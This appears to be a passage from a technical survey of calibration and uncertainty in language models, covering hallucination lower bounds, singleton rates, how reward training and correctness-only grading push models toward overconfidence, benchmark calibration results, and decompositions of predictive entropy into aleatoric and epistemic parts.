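The proof treats the two kinds of classification mistake separately. Each error that the classifier accepts makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test but more than $1/|E|$ of the model's output, so accepted errors are at least twice as common in the output as in the test. The other mistakes are valid texts below the threshold. If 30% of real text lies below the threshold, then 30% of the model's output does too, give or take $\delta$. Each valid text there has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together they make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the output, which is a small part of that 30%. The rest of the 30% must be errors.

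This example uses 100 people whose birthdays come up equally often. The model has learned 50 of the birthdays and has never seen the other 50, none of which is January 1. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". Real text always gives the date. In this version with questions, the threshold is 1/364 and the middle term is 2/364. The table compares three models that differ only on the unseen birthdays.

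| Answer for unseen birthdays | Classification error | δ | Lower bound on errors | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each date with probability 1/365 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.495 | 0.499 |
| Always "January 1" | 0.25 | 0.5 | None | 0.5 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0.25 | 0.5 | None | 0 |

All three models fail to recognize the 50 unseen dates, which are a quarter of the test. The first is calibrated, and its error rate is almost exactly the lower bound. The other two are miscalibrated, so the bound does not constrain their error rates, and only one of them avoids errors.

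Pretraining pushes models away from the third row, because real text contains the dates and a model that gives them zero probability has an infinite loss. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system that looks up answers in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Later training can move a model towards this behavior, although scoring that rewards guessing discourages it.

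The *Nature* paper also concludes that a model trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated. This is true only of calibration as measured by $\delta$, which compares the model's output with real text, and not of whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy. The third model could state a confidence of 1/365 in any particular date, and that would match its accuracy.

### Facts seen only once

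The bound depends on how many facts are missing from the training data, which nobody can count directly. I. J. Good published a method in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating this from the available data. The share of examples that appear exactly once, called the singleton rate, is roughly the probability that the next example will be new. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's four times, Marie Curie's four times, and two other people's once each. The singleton rate is 2 in 10, so about 20% of further mentions should concern someone new.

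Kalai and Vempala connected this estimate to hallucination in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), and the later papers add questions and the option to abstain. They consider arbitrary facts, where the right answer to each question is a random choice that no other fact helps to predict. For $N$ training examples with singleton rate $sr$, and at least $m$ wrong answers to every question, with probability at least 99%

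$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt N} - \delta.$$

If 20% of birthday mentions in the training data are singletons, meaning the birthday appears only once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors need not be on the singletons, which the model may have memorized. The share of singletons only indicates how many facts the model never saw.

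The correction for sample size can be large. With a singleton rate of 0.2, $m = 364$ and $\delta = 0$, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 0.18 for 100 million examples but only 0.08 for a million, and there is no guarantee for 10,000. When $N$ is large, the bound is nearly as high as it could be, because Kalai and colleagues prove that some calibrated algorithm has an error rate of at most about $sr$.

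Singletons do not account for all hallucinations. Training text mentions most capital cities many times, so their singleton rate is near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But books and articles also tend to appear many times, such as in reference lists and on authors' web pages, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store such titles less reliably than a database would. Singletons also do not explain errors in counting letters, which occur because a model that processes text as tokens does not receive individual letters.

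### Tests and criticisms of the bound

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the singleton result on models small enough to control completely. They trained simple statistical models, which predict each word from the one before, on facts about films. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model would have hallucinated more, but these models became less calibrated as the share of singletons rose, and the bound allows a less calibrated model to hallucinate less.

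They also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating some training examples. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times near the end of fine-tuning a small neural network on invented biographies, hallucinations fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucinations, and only early repetition reduced them, by 8–10%. Miscalibration therefore helps only if it moves probability towards facts the model has learned, which it does not do in the "January 1" model above.

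Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that calibration is not the real cause of hallucination. They work in Kalai and Vempala's original setting, where true statements are a tiny fraction of possible ones and all statements absent from the training data are equally likely to be true. Almost anything new a model writes is therefore false, whether or not the model is calibrated. They use "innovation" for the probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. They prove that calibration implies innovation when enough facts are missing, and that innovation implies hallucination with high probability. In this setting, a miscalibrated model can avoid errors only by repeating its training data.

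The assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and correctly add two numbers it has never seen together. Kalai and Vempala accept this and see no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about systematic facts. Other assumptions probably make the bound too low. Real training text contains errors and states the same fact in many ways, and Kalai and colleagues expect both to increase hallucination.

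### Evidence from multiple-choice questions

An early study, *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), found that T5 and similar models were not well calibrated at answering questions, despite their high accuracy.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic's base models with up to 52 billion parameters. They labeled the possible answers with letters, so that each answer was a single token. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples.

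Calibration also depended heavily on the question format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. The models were well calibrated when judging whether a proposed answer was true, except that the largest was overconfident near 0 and 1. Judging their own answers was harder, and without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved calibration and, to a lesser extent, AUROC.

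Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, the probability that they would answer a question correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the share that were correct as the target. The predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.864. The skill carried over only partly to unfamiliar tasks. On a story-completion task, the AUROC was only 0.606 and the predictions were far too low. Training on several kinds of task fixed most of this.

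OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) included a similar result, which Kalai and colleagues reprint. On questions with four options, the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy. *SupportCal* (2026) found that base models were generally better calibrated on medical exam questions than the assistants built from them. Base models are calibrated well enough to serve as a reference for other models. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used the base model Gemma-3-12B to adjust GPT-4o's confidences without any graded answers, which reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070.

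### From tokens to meanings

Calibration over tokens does not guarantee calibration over meanings. Pretraining never directly scores the probability of a semantic class, such as all the ways of answering "Paris". Kalai and Vempala point out that trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated over tokens even though the sentences they produce are unreliable.

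Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether models are calibrated over the meanings of their answers. For each question, they sampled 50 answers from a model, grouped them by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments, covering models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a single phrase or a full sentence. Larger models were no better calibrated than small ones, unlike in the multiple-choice tests of Kadavath and colleagues.

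Nakkiran and colleagues extend the loss argument from tokens to meanings. They prove that a model is calibrated over semantic classes exactly when no adjustment based on its confidence in the most probable class would lower its loss. They assume that pretraining finds every such adjustment that is easy to learn. To make "Paris" less probable in all its wordings, a model has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards, which is easy only if it can already predict how often it will answer "Paris". So a base model should be calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't identify the right answer.

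The main exception among base models fits this account. They became poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, presumably because they could not predict the final answer before working it out. They were underconfident because the most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. For example, if the right answer gets 60% of the samples on every problem, accuracy is 100% but confidence is only 60%.

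Nakkiran and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by training small add-ons for Qwen2.5 base models that predicted, from the question alone, the distribution of answers each model would give. The models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated. This supports the explanation, but the test used only one set of school mathematics problems, and parts of the theory remain unproved, including the claim that pretraining finds every easy adjustment.

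The theory also covers only questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where the answer people often write is wrong. Kadavath and colleagues found their largest models well calibrated on TruthfulQA, but their prompts listed the right answer among the options.

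## What post-training does to calibration, and how current models score

Pretraining tends to remove miscalibration because miscalibration raises the loss. Most later training maximizes a reward that depends only on the answer, so it doesn't penalize a badly wrong probability. Supervised fine-tuning is an exception because it still minimizes cross-entropy.

### Reward maximization as reweighting

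A model trained for reward alone can lose much of what it learned in pretraining, so developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the usual objective. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model's distribution over answers, $q$ the new model's distribution and $r(y)$ the reward for answer $y$, training maximizes

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

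The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. At $\beta = 0$ only the expected reward counts, and the best policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward. For any larger $\beta$, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for $r(y)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

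$$J(q) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $q$, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when $q = \pi^*$.

Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Suppose the starting model gives two answers probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30, the more likely answer earns one more point of reward, and $\beta$ is 0.25. Its probability is multiplied by $e^4$, or about 55, relative to the other's, and the probabilities become 0.992 and 0.008. If the more likely answer is still right 70% of the time, the model is now overconfident by 29 percentage points. If the other answer had earned the extra point, its probability would have risen from 0.30 to 0.96. The new probabilities still describe how often the model gives each answer, but they no longer describe how likely each answer is to be right.

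The Bayesian reading in the 2022 paper's title treats $\pi_0$ as a prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. The new probabilities would then be calibrated if the rewards measured real evidence about which answer is true. At $\beta = 0.25$, a one-point reward counts as evidence of 55 to 1, even if the rater gave it because they liked the answer's tone. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models trained on their choices learn the same preference.

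A reward that is always accurate has a similar effect. For example, a model might face many two-answer questions that it cannot tell apart, where its favored answer is right 70% of the time. If the reward depends only on correctness, the favored answer has an average reward of 0.7 and the other 0.3, a gap of 0.4. The table shows the favored answer's probability after training, starting from 0.70.

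| β | One-point reward gap | Correctness-only reward (average gap 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.777 |
| 0.5 | 0.945 | 0.839 |
| 0.25 | 0.992 | 0.920 |
| 0.1 | Above 0.9999 | 0.992 |

This training makes the model more accurate, and the overconfidence is a by-product. A model that samples answers in proportions of 70 to 30 is right only 58% of the time, while one that always gives the favored answer is right 70% of the time. The training can preserve discrimination, because in this example a favored answer that is right more often still gets a higher probability. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so the formula shows the direction of the change better than its size.

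### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best policy under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, and abstaining scores 0, so any answer with some chance of being right does better. For example, guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365.

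They examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Developers who want high scores have a reason to train for these benchmarks, and a reward based only on correctness builds the same rule into training.

Kalai and colleagues reproduce figures from OpenAI's GPT-5 system card that show how much this can hide. The figures come from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

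| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, as a share of answers given | 46% | 24% |
| Score if each wrong answer costs 1 point | −4 | −51 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini comes out slightly ahead, although it was wrong almost three times as often.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the best policy. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

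$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. The instructions have to state the threshold, since otherwise a cautious model and a bold one are simply betting on different penalties.

A model can guess without being overconfident, for example by guessing a birthday and stating a confidence of 1/365. But if grading counts only correctness, training doesn't reward the model for stating its confidence accurately. It also teaches the model not to abstain, though abstaining is the simplest way to show a user that the model doesn't know.

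### Assistants of 2023

The best-known comparison is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, and post-training significantly weakened that match. Post-training barely changed the model's average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, which was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. It also greatly improved GPT-4's results on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, so the same training can make a model more truthful and less well calibrated.

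GPT-4's post-training had several stages, and the plots don't show which one made its calibration worse. Nakkiran and colleagues separated two of these stages by comparing three versions of the open-weight model Mistral 7B: the base model, a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and a version that had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Only the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. The reweighting argument predicts this result, because DPO has the same reweighted optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

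Higher accuracy can hide this damage. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on one dataset with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO in turn. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but left discrimination roughly unchanged. Similarly, a model whose confidence is always 95% looks better calibrated when its accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, even though its confidence is no more informative.

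If training distorts the probabilities of answers, the number a model writes down might still be usable. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested this on five assistants. Several of them did not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers estimated the probability of an answer from its share of ten samples. They compared that share with stated confidence on trivia, science and TruthfulQA questions. In one prompt the model gave a single guess with a probability, and in another it listed four guesses with a probability for each. These are the ECEs on the science questions:

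| Model | Share of samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Most of the gain here came from having the models list alternative guesses. With a single guess, stated confidence was only slightly better than sampling for the two OpenAI models and worse for both versions of Claude. On trivia, stated confidence beat sampling for all five models even with a single guess, and GPT-4's ECE fell from 0.078 to 0.024. None of the prompts worked well on TruthfulQA, where ECE was between 0.198 and 0.372 even with four guesses.

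Better calibration sometimes came with worse ranking of answers by how likely they were to be correct. Tian and colleagues measured how accuracy rises as a system answers only the questions it is most confident about. On trivia, that measure fell from 0.915 to 0.839 for Claude 1 and from 0.865 to 0.793 for Llama 2 when the models stated their confidence instead of having it estimated by sampling. These results are from 2023 assistants, and the later comparisons described above found that no method was consistently better.

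### Outcomes the input cannot settle

Trivia questions have definite answers, so an ideal model would give each right answer a probability of 1. On such questions it is hard to tell an overconfident model from an ignorant one. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, avoided this problem by asking about outcomes that the information in the question doesn't determine. They gave 17 models ten facts about a person from the 2018 American Community Survey, such as age and place of birth, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. People who match on all ten facts can have different incomes, so even the best predictor must often give probabilities far from 0 and 1. XGBoost, a standard statistical method, had an ECE of 0.00 after training on data from 1.5 million other people, though its accuracy was only 82%.

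The researchers asked a multiple-choice question and read the probability from the tokens A and B. Separately, they asked for the probability as a number.

| Model | Multiple choice: base | Multiple choice: tuned | Number: base | Number: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
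| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Yi 34B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Instruction tuning raised the multiple-choice ECE in six of the eight pairs. The base models were also badly calibrated, but in the opposite direction. Their probabilities clustered around 0.5 even for people whose income was fairly predictable, whereas the tuned models often gave probabilities near 0 or 1. Llama 3 70B went from 7 points of underconfidence to 22 points of overconfidence, while its AUROC stayed at 0.86. The tuned version's Brier score was 0.27, worse than the 0.23 it would have scored by giving everyone a 37% chance of being a high earner, which was the actual share.

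The base models' failure limits the previous section's argument that pretraining produces calibration. That argument applies to questions that resemble the training text, and a quiz question that follows a bulleted list of census answers probably does not resemble that text.

Cruz and colleagues also varied how much information Mixtral 8x7B received, starting with two facts and adding two at a time. With less information, both the base and tuned versions gave appropriately less confident answers. But the standard deviation of the tuned version's probabilities was between 0.16 and 0.41, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 for the base version. Tuning pushed the probabilities apart even when the facts could barely predict income. A multiplier would have the same effect. However, "instruction tuning" covers different mixtures of methods in these models, and the experiment cannot isolate the effect of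 any one method.

Asking for a number lowered the ECE of seven of the eight tuned models in the table. It also lowered the ECE of GPT-4o mini, which has no public base version, from 0.24 to 0.05. AUROC usually fell a little. Cruz and colleagues conclude that tuning improves calibration when models answer with numbers, but the support for this is weak because it held in only four of the eight pairs on the income task.

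An acceptable average can also hide errors about particular groups. Among respondents with the same actual chance of a high income, the tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black respondents a probability 17 points lower on average than it gave Asian respondents. Most other models had smaller differences.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is the most widely reported test that includes a calibration figure. It consists of 2,500 very hard questions from academic experts, and each model states a confidence with its answer. The figure is a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root. It is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives these results as of February 18, 2026:

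| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error (%) | Highest possible average confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |

The last column adds accuracy and RMS calibration error. This sum is an upper limit on a model's average confidence, which cannot exceed its accuracy by more than the RMS error. Calibration error falls sharply from the bottom of the table to the top, but the upper limit changes little. Much of the improvement could therefore come from models getting more questions right while stating about the same confidence.

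The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* shows further progress by late 2026. Its most accurate entry answers 54.8% of questions correctly and has a calibration error of 39%. Nine of the ten most accurate entries have a published calibration error, ranging from 20% to 57%, compared with 76% to 89% among the ten least accurate. Models with nearly the same accuracy on these questions can still differ greatly in calibration. The entry with the 20% error has an accuracy of 46.5%, so its average confidence is at most about 67%, while another entry has an accuracy of 46.4% and an error of 51%.

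These errors overstate how overconfident models are in ordinary use. Contributors could submit a question only if several leading models of the time failed it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets ten wrong. On a test built from only those ten questions, it would have 90% confidence and no right answers. The questions were selected using older models, but many of them probably still mislead newer ones. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the errors, because a confident right answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong. In July 2025 the research organization FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the test's makers partly replicated this finding.

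### Other tests from 2026

Some 2026 models have small gaps between confidence and accuracy on easier material. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) asked models to tell real portraits from generated ones and state their confidence. Among the models tested in June, Llama 4 Maverick averaged 87.5% confidence with 58.3% accuracy, and Mistral Medium 3.1 was overconfident by 28 points. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Its confidence was also 8.5 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. This difference was 9.3 points for Claude Fable 5, 12.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna, and at most 7.8 for the June models.

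GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse when it had to find answers in source material. In the September 2026 audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, it stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. It gave nearly all its answers at least 90% confidence, so the numbers were little help in choosing which answers to check. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the plain version of the test and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Calibration depends on the test as well as the model, so GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect average on portraits is weak evidence of its calibration elsewhere.

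Forecasting its own success was harder still for the frontier model tested in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026). The model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis, then attempted them.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 5.3% |
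| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0% |

It solved nine, or 10.3%, though its average forecast was 61.7%. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351. Forecasting 0.5 every time would have given a better Brier score of 0.25, and forecasting 0.103 every time would have given 0.093. The AUROC was 0.714, so the forecasts would still have helped someone choose which conjectures to spend computing time on, but with only nine successes that AUROC is uncertain. A common cause of the overconfidence was that the model had reduced a conjecture to a plausible intermediate claim and treated this as nearly a proof.

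ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 models in July on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some required arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts the model could hardly know, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Giving random answers with 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that.

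A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best models. But the Brier score also depends on accuracy, which was 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 70.5% for the volunteer. Giving those percentages as the confidence for every question would have produced scores of 0.143 and 0.208. Varying confidence from question to question improved Gemini's score by 0.040 and the volunteer's by 0.103. The volunteer was much better at telling their own right answers from wrong ones, though this is only one person.

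Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question in this test, but its calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam was 46%. The difference fits the finding in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) that models become more overconfident as tasks get harder, because their stated confidence falls less than their accuracy does.

### Model size and reasoning

Models that reason before answering generally state more informative confidences than other models, but making a model larger or letting it reason for longer does not reliably improve calibration. The clearest evidence that reasoning models do better comes from *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The correlation between stated confidence and the actual chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models, including o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.48 for the other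 models. The reasoning models also used a finer scale, with multiples of 5% making up 61% of their confidences, compared with 91% for the others. A high correlation, like a high AUROC, does not guarantee calibration. The reasoning models were also mostly newer and stronger, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

More reasoning had little effect once a model already reasoned at moderate length. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort, and its Brier score was 0.141 at low, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. They also cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test with many unanswerable questions, on which training for reasoning could make models worse at abstaining. This would make sense if that training rewarded only correctness.

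In the same comparison, the larger model of each generation always had a better Brier score than the smaller one. Larger models also tend to get more answers right, and that alone can improve the score. Cruz and colleagues, who measured ECE separately, found that size reliably improved AUROC but not calibration, and that differences between model families were larger than differences between sizes. Newer models did not always score better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, among the most recent of Google's models in ConfidenceBench, had a worse Brier score than both Gemini 2.5 models.

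## Why predictive entropy mixes the two kinds of uncertainty

On the census questions about income, a good model has to spread its probability over both answers. On a trivia question, the same spread means the model doesn't know the answer. Predictive entropy, the entropy of a model's probabilities for the possible answers to one question, is the same in both cases. Semantic entropy has the same problem, because it is predictive entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning.

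### Comparing a prediction with the true distribution

Let $p^*$ be the true distribution of answers to a question and $p$ the model's distribution, both over semantic classes. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two and split it into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(p^*, p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

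This is the definition of KL divergence with its terms rearranged. The entropy of the true distribution depends only on the question, so no model can lower it. Calling all of the KL divergence epistemic assumes that the model could in principle represent $p^*$, so that better training would reduce the divergence to zero.

The model's own entropy, $H(p)$, does not appear in the equation. The table shows three predictions for a question with two possible answers and gives all uncertainties in bits.

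| Prediction | Truth | Predictive entropy | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 50/50 | 100/0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 99/1 | 50/50 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 2.33 | 3.33 |

The epistemic part of the last row is

$$0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.01} = -0.49 + 2.82 = 2.33.$$

A 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit whether the model has nothing left to learn or doesn't know which answer is right. The 99/1 prediction has by far the lowest entropy, yet it is the furthest from the truth. If only the first answer were right, the 99/1 prediction would still have an entropy of 0.08 bits, but its epistemic uncertainty would be just 0.01 bits.

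### Disagreement within an ensemble

Nobody knows $p^*$ for most questions. A common substitute is an ensemble, in which several models, or variants of one model, answer the same question. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, give the standard formula, from 2018 work by Depeweg and colleagues. If $p_\theta$ is the prediction of ensemble member $\theta$ and $\bar p$ is the average of all the predictions, then

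$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[H(p_\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

The first term on the right is the members' average entropy. The second is the mutual information, which measures how much uncertainty about the answer would fall if we learned which member is right. It is high when the members are individually confident but disagree.

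For the fair coin from the beginning, every ensemble member predicts 50/50, so the average entropy is 1 bit and the mutual information is 0. For the coin with two heads or two tails, half the members are certain of heads and half of tails, so the average entropy is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. The average prediction is 50/50 for both coins, but comparing the members' individual predictions distinguishes them.

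However, every term in this formula depends only on the models' predictions, not on the truth. If every member predicts 99/1 when the truth is 50/50, the mutual information is 0, although the KL divergence between the truth and the prediction is 2.33 bits. Models trained on similar text may well share such errors, but not all of them. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the 5% of answers for which a single model's samples showed the least uncertainty. Other models disagreed more with the wrong answers in this group than with the right ones.

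Ensembles also take so much compute that Walha and colleagues consider them infeasible for large language models. Even an ensemble of fine-tuned variants requires access to the model's weights. Researchers have therefore looked for less compute-intensive ways to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

### Questions with one right answer

Tomov and colleagues explain why predictive entropy has done well in most published tests. Those tests use questions with a single right answer $y^*$, so the true distribution has zero entropy and the epistemic uncertainty reduces to

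$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p) = -\log_2 p(y^*).$$

High entropy then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty, because the prediction cannot give a high probability to any answer, including the right one. With four possible answers and an entropy of at least 1 bit, no answer can have a probability above 0.81, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.30 bits. An entropy of at least 1.5 bits raises that minimum to 0.63 bits. At 2 bits, every answer has a probability of 0.25 and the epistemic uncertainty is exactly 2 bits.

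Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee because a model can be confidently wrong, but a model with a low average loss cannot be confidently wrong often. Suppose 80% of a model's predictions have an entropy of at most 0.47 bits, so each gives one answer a probability of at least 0.9. If that answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 0.1, and the loss is at least 3.32 bits. If the average loss over all questions is 0.3 bits, such mistakes can make up at most 0.3/3.32, or 9%, of all predictions, which is 11% of the confident ones. The other 89% of the confident predictions have an epistemic uncertainty of at most 0.15 bits.

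In general, let $\delta$ be the entropy threshold, $\gamma$ the lowest probability that the favored answer can have below that threshold, and $L$ the average loss. Then

$$P\bigl(D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le -\log\gamma \,\big|\, H(p) \le \delta\bigr) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{L}{-\log(1-\gamma)\;P(H(p)\le\delta)}.$$

This describes a set of questions as a whole, so the model could still be confidently wrong every time on one small topic, such as a common misconception.

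High mutual information also implies high epistemic uncertainty when there is only one right answer. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so a high value implies high entropy, which in that case implies high epistemic uncertainty.

### Questions with several right answers

Both guarantees fail when a question can have several right answers. A model may then need high entropy to match the true distribution of answers, and low entropy may mean that the model is leaving out valid ones.

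Tomov and colleagues prove that no other formula based on the predictive distribution could do better. For any prediction $p$ over $K$ answers, the true distribution might be exactly $p$, in which case the epistemic uncertainty is 0. Or the only right answer might be the one with the lowest probability under $p$. That probability is at most $1/K$, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least $\log_2 K$ bits. Entropy, the highest probability and every other function of $p$ have the same value in both cases. For a 99/1 prediction, the epistemic uncertainty could be 0 or as high as 6.64 bits.

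Mutual information can mislead in the same way. If each of $K$ ensemble members is certain of a different answer, the mutual information is $\log_2 K$, the maximum. But if the $K$ answers are equally likely, the average prediction matches the true distribution and has no epistemic uncertainty. This counterexample works only if we judge the ensemble by its average, since every member is badly wrong on its own.

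The proof covers only what someone can infer from $p$ alone, and information about the question can help. For example, if we knew that all $K$ answers were equally likely, we could calculate the epistemic uncertainty exactly:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p) = -\log_2 K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_y \log_2 p(y).$$

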